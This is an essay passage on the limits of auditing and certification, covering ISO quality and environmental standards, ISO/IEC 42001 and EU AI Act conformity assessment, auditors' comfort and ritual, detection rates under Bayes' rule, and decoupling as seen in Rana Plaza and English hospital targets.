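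Legal defence is a less attractive reason. If investors sue an auditor for negligence, she has to show that she did what a competent auditor would have done. A file of tested controls and signed checklists helps her show this, unlike a note that the finance director seemed untrustworthy. The file protects her whether or not it helps anyone who relies on her report.

Auditing has at times moved back toward direct inspection. In the late 1930s it emerged that McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had invented about $19 million of its assets, much of it stock in warehouses that did not exist. Its auditors had examined the paperwork without visiting the warehouses or writing to the supposed customers. The American accounting profession responded in 1939 by making it standard practice to observe the stock count and confirm debts with customers. Auditors of company accounts therefore test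 controls and also inspect some of the stock. Power's premise fits them less well than it fits the quality audits that developed later, where the system can be the whole subject of the audit.

### From BS 5750 to ISO 14001

Quality audits of this kind grew out of weapons procurement. Defence ministries could not inspect every shell and radio they bought, so after the Second World War they began requiring suppliers to run documented quality systems and sent people to check those systems. The British Standards Institution published a civilian version, BS 5750, in 1979. In a 1982 white paper, the British government promoted certification as a way to make British industry more competitive. In 1987 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) drew heavily on the British standard for its 9000 series, of which ISO 9001 became the best known. ISO has at times counted more than a million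 valid ISO 9001 certificates in its surveys.

Certification moved the checking from customers to outside certification bodies. Defence ministries had audited their own suppliers, but a company seeking ISO 9001 certification hires a certification body and shows the certificate to all its customers. A supplier with fifty customers can then go through one audit instead of fifty. But the customers can no longer ask their own questions, and the supplier chooses and pays the auditor.

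People in the trade used to joke that a firm could get certified for making concrete lifejackets, provided it documented the process and made every one the same. The 2000 revision partly addressed this complaint by requiring companies to monitor customer satisfaction and keep improving the system. It still set no level of quality for any product, and could hardly have done so, because the same text has to apply to bakeries, law firms and shipyards.

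ISO 14001, first published in 1996, applies the method to the environment. A company writes an environmental policy with general goals, assigns responsibilities, trains its staff, monitors its performance against the goals and acts on what it finds. It may declare its own conformity or bring in an outside certifier. The company must commit to obeying the law and to continual improvement, but the standard contains no limits on emissions. Two chemical plants can therefore hold the same certificate even if one emits ten times as much as the other, as long as each has set goals and is working towards them.

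### How certified companies turned out

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), by David Levine and Michael Toffel, gives indirect evidence that control of control has some substance. It compares nearly a thousand companies in California, some that adopted ISO 9001 and a matched group that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment, payroll and average pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

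These are good results for ISO 9001, but it is hard to know what caused them. Some customers buy only from certified suppliers, so a certificate could bring in orders and keep a company in business without any change on the factory floor. Managers who expect to be in business in five years may also be more willing to pay for certification. Matching on size, industry and past performance reduces this problem but can't remove it, since managers know things about their prospects that don't appear in the data. The injury figures are some evidence that the work itself changed, because ISO 9001 is not a safety standard and few customers would choose a supplier for its injury rate. The change was small, though, and Levine and Toffel studied outcomes for employers and employees, not whether the products got better.

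For ISO 14001, researchers can compare certification with pollution, which is closer to the standard's purpose, but the results conflict. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005), using records from thousands of American facilities, found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than others. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Ann Terlaak (2005) found no link between certification and better environmental performance. Part of the difficulty is that clean plants may join to get credit for being clean, while dirty ones may join to calm the neighbours and see fewer government inspectors. If both kinds join, a simple comparison between certified and uncertified plants can produce almost any result.

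Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann (2011) looked at how thoroughly each facility had put ISO 14001 into practice. Certified facilities overall did not perform significantly better than uncertified ones, but those that had implemented the standard well did. Facilities with a low level of implementation, which Ferron Vilchez (2016) describes as not having invested much time or money in maintaining and updating the system, did not differ significantly from facilities that had never adopted the standard. Ferron Vilchez sensibly assumes that managers can adopt the standard, decline it or adopt it symbolically.

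An invented example shows how this could explain some of the conflict. Suppose 100 certified plants each emit 100 tonnes a year. Thirty implement the standard seriously and cut their emissions by 20%, while the other seventy get the certificate and change nothing. Average emissions fall to 94 tonnes. A study could easily miss a 6% fall amid normal variation in production, and a study with a few more serious plants in its sample could easily find a fall. Both would be right about their samples. However, a customer who picks one of these certified suppliers at random has only a 30% chance of getting a plant that has changed anything.

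Olivier Boiral (2007) studied nine certified organizations in Canada to see what adopting ISO 14001 meant in practice. He found that much of the adoption was ceremonial, with the documented system only loosely connected to daily work, and he called the standard a "rational myth". Nine cases are too few to show how common this is, but they help explain how a plant could pass its audits and still be in the group that Aravind and Christmann found no better than uncertified plants.

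The evidence therefore supports a weaker premise than Power's. Auditing a management system is compatible with real improvement, and well-run systems seem to go with better results. But the certificate is a poor guide to which plants have a well-run system, because it is pass or fail, and the difference that mattered in Aravind and Christmann's study was among plants that had passed. A certifier who spends several days in a plant probably has a fair idea of how well its system is run, but issues the same certificate either way. Publishing a grade would give customers more information, though it would also give plants a reason to pursue the grade itself.

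### ISO/IEC 42001 and the behaviour of a model

In December 2023 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for organizations that develop or use AI. It has the same structure as the current versions of ISO 9001 and ISO 14001. The organization writes an AI policy and objectives, and assesses both the risks and how its systems could affect individuals and society. It then considers the 38 controls in an annex, which cover matters such as data quality, documentation and the reporting of concerns, and gives reasons for any it leaves out. It audits itself, and its senior managers review the results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

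An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an outside auditor examined a management system within a stated scope and concluded from a sample of evidence that it met the standard. The scope might be the whole company or a single product. The auditor does not certify that a model gives correct answers, treats groups of people equally or refuses dangerous requests. The standard contains no maximum error rate and no test that every model must pass.

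Two hypothetical companies sell software for ranking job applicants, and each assesses the risk that its software will reject qualified people. The first accepts wrongly rejecting 2% of them, and the second accepts 15% because its clients mostly want speed. Both run their tests on schedule, record the results, investigate anything above their limits and get a director to approve the remaining risk. An auditor may question whether the 15% limit takes proper account of applicants, since the standard calls for an assessment of effects on people. But if the second company has made that assessment and justified its limit, both can be certified. Their certificates look the same, even though the second company allows over seven times the rate of wrongful rejections. The same problem arises under laws that have auditors check an AI developer against its own safety framework.

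The certificate also stays in force when a company replaces its model, as long as the company follows its procedure for doing so. This is useful when models change every few months, since a certificate for one version would soon be out of date. It also means the certificate can outlast every model that existed when the auditor visited.

There are decent arguments for auditing the management systems of AI companies. A company that logs incidents and assigns someone to read the log will probably notice trouble earlier than one that doesn't. Auditors also need an agreed standard, and for many uses nobody has agreed how a model should behave. But cost, the main reason financial auditors moved towards auditing systems, is a weaker argument for AI. Cutting open a loaf to inspect it destroys it, and tracing an invoice takes time, but a tester can put ten thousand invented applications through ranking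 software in an afternoon and run them again after every update. The main expense is deciding which applicants the software should have ranked highly.

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to have followed adopters over many years, as researchers did with ISO 9001. Until someone does, the ISO 14001 results are a reasonable guide to what to ask. A buyer who sees the certificate should ask for the scope, the limits the company set for itself and its latest test results.

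### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Article 17 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to have a documented quality-management system. The quality-management system must cover, among other things, design, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. High-risk systems include those for hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and biometric identification, and some AI that forms part of products such as medical devices.

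Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the Act also sets requirements for the AI system itself. The system must keep logs, allow human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling it, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks both the management system and the evidence about the product. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including frontier models. The conformity assessment applies when someone builds one of these models into a high-risk system, not merely because the model is powerful.

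Under internal control, the provider does the assessment itself. It verifies that its quality-management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. Nobody outside the company takes part, so this is not an audit. It is closer to the bakery's managers signing their own accounts, except that the authorities may later ask for the documents. They can also fine a provider that breaks its obligations up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or, for small companies, whichever is lower). Most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, credit and education, use this procedure.

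The alternative is to use a notified body, an organization that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments. It audits the quality-management system, examines the technical documentation and can ask for further tests or run its own. It can see the training and test data where it needs to, but it can access the trained model only after other reasonable ways of verifying conformity have proved insufficient. Afterwards it periodically audits the management system and may test the product again during those audits. Its identification number appears beside the CE mark, so an informed buyer can tell that an outside organization was involved.

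Notified bodies matter mainly for biometric systems. The provider of a biometric system may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must go to a notified body. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, and common specifications are those the Commission has adopted in their place. AI in a medical device or a similar product goes through that product's existing assessment, which may or may not involve a notified body.

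The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

Late standards were a large part of the reason. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline. Their draft on quality management, prEN 18286, was the first to go out for public comment, in October 2025, and at that time they aimed to have the main standards ready towards the end of 2026. They wrote a new text instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001, which starts from the organization's own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may help a provider get organized, but unlike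 a harmonised standard, it does not create a legal presumption that the provider complies with the Act.

When a standard is missing, a company selling facial recognition has to bring in a notified body, while a company selling hiring software has to work out for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is and confirm to itself that it has reached it.

Hiring a notified body does not guarantee that anyone will examine the product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap, unapproved industrial silicone. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, made eight announced visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008. It never had the implants tested or examined the business records, which might have shown what silicone the company was buying. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified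 bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, though they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

PIP is the kind of case Power had in mind, because its quality system satisfied auditors even though its implants should never have been sold. The case also shows that audit design can change. The EU's newer rules for medical devices require notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples. The AI Act's procedure, as adopted in 2024, allows but does not require notified bodies to run further tests during their periodic audits.

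### Who checks the checker

If the supermarket can't take the bakery's word for its bread, it also needs a reason to take the certifier's. The usual reason given is that somebody checks the certifier too. National accreditation bodies, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, review certifiers' files and watch some of their audits. Accreditation bodies from other countries then evaluate these national bodies. Similarly, national authorities supervise the notified bodies under the AI Act, and the European Commission can investigate if it doubts a notified body's competence.

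Each extra checker sees less of the bakery's work. Suppose the certifier spends four days a year at the bakery and the accreditation body watches one in every hundred of the certifier's audits. On average, someone from the accreditation body then spends one day at the bakery every 25 years. The foreign colleagues who evaluate the accreditation body read files about how it reviews files, and may never enter a bakery.

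Power describes a regress in which distrust of each checker creates demand for another, and remarks that in practice it has to stop somewhere. Wherever it stops, people are trusting someone whom nobody has checked. In accreditation, it stops with the accreditation bodies evaluating each other. This has some merit, because they know the work and have some interest in preventing a careless member from devaluing everyone's certificates. But they also have an interest in avoiding scandal, and if they share a mistaken view of what to check, evaluating each other won't reveal it.

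The regress is a serious problem only if every checker depends on the one below. A checker at any level can inspect the work directly instead of the files, as the French inspectors did at PIP. The supermarket can buy a loaf and cut it open, and if it does this often enough, it needs to trust the certifier much less. This is easy because anyone can recognise an underbaked loaf. A regulator with a copy of the hiring software could send it test applications just as easily, but would first have to decide which applicants deserved an interview.

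## Comfort and ritual: what a clean audit report tells its readers

A supermarket can check a bakery's bread by cutting open a loaf, but most people who rely on an audit see only the result. The bakery's shareholders receive a signed opinion that the accounts give a true and fair view, and they worry less about their money. Power's third premise is that they would worry less even if the auditor had almost no chance of finding anything wrong.

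### What "ritual" means

Power calls such audits rituals of verification, but the word "ritual" has several meanings. In the mildest sense, a ritual is a procedure repeated in a set order. The bakery's auditor watches the staff count the flour sacks at the end of every financial year, and a pilot runs through the same checklist before every take-off. Nobody should object to this, since a set order helps people remember every step.

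A ritual can also give something a new standing. A company's figures become audited accounts when the right person signs them, just as two people become married when they say certain words in front of a registrar. The signature doesn't change the figures, but the bank will now lend against them. Maltby points out that Power's 1994 chapter ends by describing newly noticed dangers as "ritually purified", and she compares his auditor to a priest.

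People who call an audit a ritual often mean that it is an empty show, a search that could not have found anything. An auditor puts on such a show, perhaps without knowing it, if she inspects sixty temperature sheets that the oven operator filled in at his desk without checking the oven.

An audit can be ceremonial and still be useful. A criminal trial follows a fixed procedure and is full of ceremony, yet it can establish who robbed the bank. Power's argument is mainly about ceremony, and it does not by itself show that auditors find nothing. More recently, he has endorsed as generally compelling the sociological explanation that organizations adopt practices of doubtful efficacy for their symbolic power, though he adds that regulation also forces them to. This explains why a company might want the ceremony, but judging how well the auditors searched for problems requires examining their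 work.

Ceremony can be most of what an audience sees. The accounting firm Deloitte officially scrutinises the votes for the British Academy of Film and Television Arts (BAFTA) film awards. *And the BAFTA goes to* draws on 36 interviews with people at BAFTA and Deloitte, voting members, sponsors, award winners and commentators. It concludes that Deloitte gives a very convincing impression of trust and assurance, and that a famous name may help. The interviews are evidence that people trust the count, but not that it is accurate. It probably is, because counting votes is easy for an accounting firm. At the 2017 Oscars, the accounting firm PwC counted the votes correctly, but one of its partners handed over the wrong envelope and the presenters announced *La La Land* as best picture instead of *Moonlight*.

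More worryingly, ceremony may hide problems with the search. Mills and Bettner (1992) argue in *Ritual and conflict in the audit profession* that the ritual use of audit procedures and standards masks conflicts in the auditor's situation. The bakery's auditor, for example, works for the shareholders, but the managers she is checking have a large say in her fee. A formal statement of independence above her signature may stop the shareholders from wondering about that.

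### How auditors become comfortable

Auditors need comfort too. An auditor can always check another invoice, but no number of invoices proves that the accounts are right, so she needs some way to decide when to stop. In *Getting Comfortable with the Numbers*, a 1993 field study of audit teams, the organization researcher Brian Pentland found that auditors worked until they felt comfortable with the numbers. He called their gut feeling an "emotional resource". *How auditors identify and report key audit matters* (Maroun and Duboisée de Ricquebourg, 2023), which is based on interviews with 42 senior staff at audit firms, takes up the phrase. It describes how standards, templates and working papers give an audit an orderly front stage, while the work backstage is messier and depends on judgement and informal advice.

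Auditors also pass comfort up through the firm. A junior carries out a test and initials the page. The senior who runs the fieldwork reviews and initials it too, a manager reviews the senior's work, and a partner signs the opinion. The partner has seen very few of the invoices. She is comfortable largely because the people below her were and she trusts them. Pentland treats this as a ritual that turns figures from the client's managers, who have reasons to exaggerate, into figures that outsiders can accept.

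It is reasonable for auditors to rely on gut feeling to some extent when deciding when to stop testing. Doctors make similar decisions, and an experienced auditor may notice things that no checklist covers, such as a finance director who answers a little too quickly. But a doctor often finds out whether the patient recovered, while an auditor who passes a bad set of accounts may never learn of it, so her gut feeling gets much less correction.

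Thomas Carrington and Bino Catasús (2007) interviewed twenty audit seniors about what made them uncomfortable during an audit. They concluded that becoming comfortable involves deciding that enough of the discomforts, though not necessarily all, have gone. The amount of comfort an audit requires also changes as different people get involved. For instance, a senior might accept the bakery's explanation for a missing delivery note, then decide she needs more when she remembers a strict partner will read the file.

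Henri Guénin-Paracini, Bertrand Malsch and Anne Marché Paillé (2014) observed and interviewed 44 professionals in the French branch of a large audit firm and found little comfort among them. According to the Smith School of Business, in *Fear and Auditing*, they saw auditors biting their nails, sweating and taking pills for stomach ache, and found that auditors relaxed only at the end of the job. The auditors were afraid of getting it wrong. One senior auditor thought the police had an easier job, because in auditing "we don't actually know if there was a crime in the first place".

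The auditors first tried to reduce this fear with what the researchers call practical intelligence, the experienced person's sense of where to look. If that didn't work, they ignored the risks that worried them, hurried through a high-risk section, or applied standard procedures without thinking about them. Guénin-Paracini and colleagues think some fear is useful because it keeps auditors vigilant, provided they are also fairly confident. Their evidence comes from one firm, but it is enough to show that an auditor can become comfortable either by finding good evidence or by no longer looking for it, and that the partner signs the same opinion in both cases.

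Some auditors go further and sign for work they have not done. In a survey of 1,526 members of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, Rhode (1978) found that half admitted they had signed off an audit step without covering it or noting the omission. The main reason was pressure to stay within the time budget. The figure includes every auditor who had ever done this, so it does not show what share of steps were skipped, and many of those steps may have been trivial. Other researchers have since repeated the finding many times. *The art of compromise?*, which draws on interviews with 15 current and former French audit seniors, looks at whether individuals and firms regard such shortcuts as legitimate.

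### How much a clean report should reassure

How comfortable the reader should be depends on how often sound and unsound companies pass. Call a company sound if its accounts contain no material error. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a company that passed is sound:

P(sound, given a pass) = (s × a) / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

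Here s is the share of companies that are sound, a is the share of sound companies that pass, and b is the share of unsound companies that pass. The detection rate, 1 − b, is the probability that the audit reports a serious fault when there is one.

Suppose that 90% of companies are sound and 98% of those pass. A weak audit also passes 90% of the unsound companies, while a strong audit passes only 20% of them. For 1,000 companies, the results are:

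| | Weak audit | Strong audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sound companies that pass | 882 of 900 | 882 of 900 |
| Unsound companies that pass | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| All companies that pass | 972 | 902 |
| Chance that a company that passed is sound | 91% | 98% |
| Chance that a company that failed is unsound | 36% | 82% |

When a company passes the weak audit, the reader's confidence in its accounts rises from 90% to about 91%, so she learns almost nothing. When it passes the strong audit, her confidence rises to about 98%, and her chance of relying on bad accounts falls from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 45. She gets the same signed page in both cases, and she rarely knows the audit's detection rate.

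She can't judge the audit by how strict it seems, either. If auditors spent months in every company and then failed half of the sound ones and half of the unsound ones, a pass would leave her confidence at 90%. A pass should raise her confidence only if sound companies pass more often than unsound ones.

A reader can't tell from the overall pass rate whether an audit is weak or strong. The weak audit passes 97.2% of companies, but the strong audit would pass the same share if 99% of companies were sound, and a reader could then be 99.8% confident in a company that passed. Telling these situations apart requires knowing how many of the companies that passed were unsound, and most of those companies won't disclose their problems. A few researchers have measured detection rates by planting errors for auditors to find, but this is unusual.

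An audit can also be much better at detecting some problems than others. The bakery's auditor might catch 80% of careless bookkeeping errors but only 10% of frauds in which the managers forge both the delivery notes and the invoices. If each problem affected one company in ten, her clean opinion should make a reader 98% confident that there is no serious carelessness but only 91% confident that there is no fraud. Shareholders who mainly fear fraud would then be taking comfort from the detection rate for careless errors.

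The same calculation applies to the auditor's feelings. If she feels comfortable at nearly all sound companies and at few unsound ones, her comfort is good evidence that a company is sound, even if she can't explain the feeling. If she skips the sections that frighten her, she becomes comfortable at more unsound companies, which raises b and makes every opinion she signs less informative.

One reform, the international standard ISA 701, gives readers a little more information. It requires auditors of listed companies to describe the "key audit matters", the issues of most significance in that year's audit. For the bakery these might include how the managers valued its ovens. Shareholders learn where the auditor concentrated her effort, but not how often that effort finds a false valuation. Maroun and Duboisée de Ricquebourg found that templates and professional standards pushed auditors towards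 uniform practice, while the judgement of the partner leading the audit introduced variation. Two reports may therefore describe different matters because different partners led the audits, and not because the companies differ.

The numbers leave out any fraud that managers never attempted because they expected an audit, so a weak audit may do some good that doesn't show in its reports. They also depend on how doubtful the reader was initially. If only half of the companies were sound, a pass from the strong audit would raise her confidence from 50% to 83%, and a pass from the weak audit would raise it to 52%. The same formula applies to a clean result from a safety test of an AI model.

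### The expectations gap

Auditing textbooks usually cover the expectations gap, the difference between what the public thinks an audit establishes and what it does establish. The public tends to expect auditors to find fraud and warn of a coming collapse, but auditors have long replied that this is not quite their job. In 1896 an English judge, Lord Justice Lopes, called the auditor a watchdog and not a bloodhound in a case about a cotton mill whose manager had exaggerated its stock for years. The court found that the auditors had not been negligent in believing him.

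In the example, suppose readers think the detection rate is 80% when it is 10%. They expect about 22 unsound companies among the 972 that passed, but there are 90.

Power makes the unusual suggestion, in a 1994 chapter that Maltby quotes, that this gap is a "political resource". Auditors can charge the high fees that go with high expectations. Regulators who require audits can point to them as proof that someone is watching banks or charities. This doesn't require anyone to lie, since the auditor's report may describe its limits accurately. But few people read that part, and neither the auditor nor the regulator has much reason to draw attention to it.

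The gap has lasted, as one would expect given how convenient it is for auditors. But it can also hurt them, because a public that expects auditors to catch fraud will blame them when they don't. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, failed to expose the fraud at Enron and broke up in 2002. The gap benefits auditors only while failures are rare or the law shields them from the cost.

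British law largely shields auditors from liability. Caparo bought shares in an electronics firm, Fidelity, and then took it over. Caparo said it had relied on audited accounts that reported a profit of £1.3 million when Fidelity had actually lost more than £400,000. In 1990 the House of Lords ruled that the auditors owed no duty of care to someone deciding whether to buy shares. On this view, the law requires an audit so that existing shareholders as a body can supervise the managers. Many readers use the report for other purposes, and if it misleads them they may have no claim against the auditor who signed it.

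### Is the public fooled?

Maltby objects to how Power describes the audience for audits. Power's argument about the gap begins with what "the public" expects, then drops the general public and ends with benefits for "regulatory publics", which seem to be the bodies that supervise banks and markets. Later in the chapter, he portrays the public as anxious and deluded, unable to tell an independent audit from a self-serving one, and with no answer to a failed audit except another audit. Maltby thinks this leads Power to overlook the people who would like auditors to fail less often.

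Maltby gives the example of charities, pressure groups and trade unions, which regularly demand environmental and social audits of companies. The companies regularly resist. If these audits were only comforting ceremonies, managers would have little reason to resist them. She also mentions Ernst & Young's audit of a Nike factory in Vietnam, which reported serious dangers to the workers even though Nike had paid for it.

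The Nike audit also supports Power's complaint that the audit society values independent validation "without public transparency." It shows that an audit can produce findings its sponsor would rather not hear, but the public learned of the results in 1997 only because somebody leaked the report. If the report had stayed private, Nike could have truthfully announced that a leading accounting firm had audited the factory.

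Other evidence supports Maltby's view that the public's expectations are not foolish. Brenda Porter (1993) surveyed auditors, their clients and users of accounts in New Zealand, and attributed 34% of the expectations gap to unreasonable expectations, 50% to standards that required too little of auditors, and 16% to auditors who fell short of existing standards. These shares depend on a judgement about which duties are worth their cost, and New Zealand in those years may not be typical. But if they are even roughly right, most of the gap came from auditors not doing things they could reasonably have done.

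Power's argument doesn't depend on the public being foolish. A reader who understands Bayes' rule will still be too comfortable if she overestimates the audit's detection rate, and nobody tells her the real one. He is right that readers can take more comfort from a clean report than the audit's ability to find problems justifies, and Maltby is right that Power's explanation is needlessly insulting. Publishing detection rates would achieve nothing if the public were deluded and wanted to stay that way, but if it is merely uninformed, publishing them might lead investors to pay more for good auditors and less for bad ones.

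Some people in the field want to go further. *Audit and the pursuit of dynamic repair* proposes treating the audit as valuable in itself, not as an appendage to managers' accounts. It also suggests treating assurance as one part of auditing, whereas auditing is usually seen as one kind of assurance. An auditor who followed this approach might tell the bakery's employees something useful about its future, even if every figure in the accounts were correct. This would narrow the gap by expanding what audits do, though auditors have often preferred to narrow it by teaching the public to expect less of them.

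### When comfort is worth having

Comfort is fine if it is warranted. Suppose a miller is deciding whether to sell the bakery £50,000 of flour on credit. He makes £3,000 if the bakery is sound and loses the £50,000 if it isn't, so he needs to be at least 94.3% confident that it is sound before the deal is worthwhile. With no audit he is 90% confident and should refuse, because he would lose £2,300 on average. If the bakery passes the weak audit, he should still refuse. If it passes the strong audit, he can expect to gain about £1,800 from the sale, which also benefits a sound bakery that needs the flour.

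If he mistakes the weak audit for the strong one, he sells the flour and loses £1,900 on average. He would have been better off with no audit, because then he would have refused.

Comfort can have value even when nobody's decision depends on it. Suppose the frail widower's daughter phones him every evening to ask whether the home help came. A strong audit of the service would let her stop worrying, which is a benefit even if the service was already excellent. A weak audit might calm her just as much, but she might also stop phoning, and her calls were probably a better check than the audit.

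The best argument for comfort without much information comes from banking. Even a sound bank can fail if enough depositors panic and withdraw their money at once, so a reassuring announcement might save it whether or not anyone has examined its loans carefully. But the same announcement would help an unsound bank keep collecting deposits, and it only works while people believe it.

In 2009, American regulators tested whether 19 large banks could survive a deeper recession. They published estimated losses for each bank and said ten needed about $75 billion more capital in total. Markets calmed, partly because the government had promised to supply any capital the banks could not raise themselves. In July 2010, European regulators tested 91 banks and failed seven. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed, but four months later the Irish government had to ask for an international rescue,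 largely because of the country's banks.

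## Decoupling, colonization and the survival of failed audits

Power's fourth premise is that an audit either leaves the work it checks untouched (decoupling) or takes it over (colonization). His fifth is that people respond to a failed audit, such as the stress test of the Irish banks, with more auditing.

### Decoupling

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan asked why so many organizations have the same plans, departments and procedures, including some that do little for the work. They answered that an organization needs the approval of outsiders, such as governments and banks, who expect a well-run organization to look a certain way. A school without a written curriculum may lose its standing and its funding, whether or not the document helps anyone learn. But the expected procedures often get in the way of the work or contradict each other. An organization can avoid these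 conflicts by adopting the procedures on paper and letting staff carry on much as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

Decoupling lasts only if nobody looks too closely. Meyer and Rowan thought that decoupled organizations keep their goals vague, leave professionals unsupervised and turn inspection into a ceremony. On Power's account, an audit can become one more procedure that an organization adopts for appearances, even though an auditor's job is to look closely.

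Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) distinguished two things that people had been calling decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out, as when the bakery's oven operator writes 95°C on every line without using the probe. In means-ends decoupling, staff carry out the policy faithfully, but it does little to achieve its purpose. This would happen if the operator measured every batch and recorded the true temperature, but customers returned the bread because it went mouldy in the bag, which had almost nothing to do with the temperatures recorded.

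An unannounced audit has a fair chance of catching an operator who ignores a procedure, but an operator who follows a procedure that doesn't achieve its purpose will pass every audit of that procedure. Bromley and Powell expected this second problem, means-ends decoupling, to become more common as outsiders demanded more monitoring, because a policy that nobody follows gets harder to hide. If they are right, stricter auditing can replace rules that staff ignore with useless rules that they follow, which takes up more of their time.

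### What the Rana Plaza audits covered

Human Rights Watch (2018) describes Rana Plaza as an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, that housed five garment factories, including Phantom Apparel. It collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing more than 1,130 people. Auditors had visited at least two of the factories in the two and a half years before the collapse, so the disaster has become a standard example of worthless auditing. Whether it is a good example depends on what the auditors had agreed to check.

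The best evidence comes from a lawsuit against Loblaw, Canada's largest retailer, which the labour-law scholar Doorey (2025) describes in *Lost in Translation*. The supplier New Wave was sewing clothes for Loblaw in the building. Loblaw's code required suppliers to provide a safe workplace and obey local law, and in 2011 Loblaw hired the auditing firm Bureau Veritas to check. Loblaw chose the firm's "basic social audit", which covered pay, working hours, and health and safety rules. The factory paid $1,200 for this audit. Bureau Veritas would have checked the building's structure for another $2,000, but Loblaw didn't ask for that. At that price, checking the structure of all 73 Bangladeshi factories that made Loblaw's clothes between 2007 and 2013 would have cost $146,000.

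Within these limits, the auditors reported 21 violations in February 2011 and nine more in 2012. In both years New Wave could not produce its factory licence, which Bureau Veritas put in its second-highest category of risk. The 2011 report also mentioned that a seventh storey was under construction and included photographs of the illegal floors. Neither Loblaw nor Bureau Veritas followed up the violations, although Loblaw's orders made up about half of New Wave's work and New Wave could hardly have ignored a threat to withdraw them. After the collapse, Loblaw's chairman said correctly that the audits did not cover structural integrity, but he was wrong to say that nothing in the reports had suggested a problem.

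The Clean Clothes Campaign, an advocacy group for garment workers, says that Bureau Veritas overlooked obvious violations in the building. This seems a little unfair to the auditors, who had photographed some of the violations. They did not explain what the photographs might mean, which was not part of the work they were paid for.

The other audit is harder to judge. In June 2012 the Indian subsidiary of TÜV Rheinland, the firm that had approved PIP's quality system, audited Phantom Apparel. Survivors and human rights groups later filed a complaint with the German government office that handles disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to OECD Watch, they alleged that the auditors had failed to report child labour, forced overtime and discrimination against women, and had called the building's construction quality good. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's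 *Social audits in the textile industry* reports that TÜV Rheinland said nobody had asked it to inspect the structure. In ECCHR's *More for show than safety*, one of the complainants concedes that this may be so but asks why the report then praised the construction. Mediation ended in 2018 without an agreement, so nobody has ruled on the allegations.

Both sorts of decoupling appear in the Loblaw case. The supplier code was a policy the company did not carry out, since it did nothing when its own auditors reported violations. The basic audit was an example of means-ends decoupling, because Bureau Veritas did what the contract required, but the contract left out the danger that killed the workers. If TÜV Rheinland's auditors missed child labour, that was a different problem, a low detection rate for a fault they were meant to find. The Ali Enterprises factory in Pakistan is a clearer case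 of this detection problem. In 2012, three weeks after it received a certificate under a labour standard that covers health and safety, the factory burned down and at least 250 workers died.

Buyers had reason to know that factory buildings could be structurally unsafe. A nearby factory building had collapsed in 2005, killing 65 people. In 2010, unions and labour groups put a review of multi-storey factories at the top of a list of demands to buyers. The American company PVH and the German company Tchibo signed a safety agreement in 2012, but it needed four more signatures to take effect and no other company signed. A Delaware court nevertheless dismissed a similar suit against American retailers, holding that they could not reasonably have been expected to take precautions against a collapse when they chose Bangladeshi suppliers.

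Ontario courts also sided with the companies, dismissing the Loblaw case in 2017 and upholding the dismissal on appeal in 2018. According to Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party*, the courts reasoned that neither the retailer nor the auditor had undertaken to inspect the structure, so neither owed the workers a duty to do so. On this reasoning, a retailer that orders a structural inspection and ignores the result may be in more legal trouble than one that never orders it, which gives companies a reason to buy narrow audits.

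A structural audit alone would not have been enough. The day before the collapse, cracks appeared in the columns and officials ordered everyone out, but managers then told the workers to come back. After the disaster, brands and unions signed the Bangladesh Accord, an enforceable agreement under which engineers inspect factories and the brands must ensure that owners make repairs. Loblaw joined in May 2013. The Accord's inspectors were asked to look for dangers that others then had to fix, and by October 2014 they had reported more than 80,000 safety problems in about 1,100 factories.

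### Colonization in English hospitals

Colonization requires an audit or measure that people cannot ignore. From 2001 the British government published a rating of zero to three stars for each National Health Service organization in England. The rating combined about 50 measures, with the most weight on a few key targets such as maximum waiting times. Managers of poorly rated organizations risked losing their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call this system "targets and terror" and compare it, half-jokingly, to Soviet planning.

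Reported waiting times fell sharply. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did, even though more people were coming. Since 1996, ambulance services had had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. Once the target counted towards their star ratings, the worst service reached nearly 70% within a year. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had waited more than a year for a planned admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the figures were 10%, 16% and 22%.

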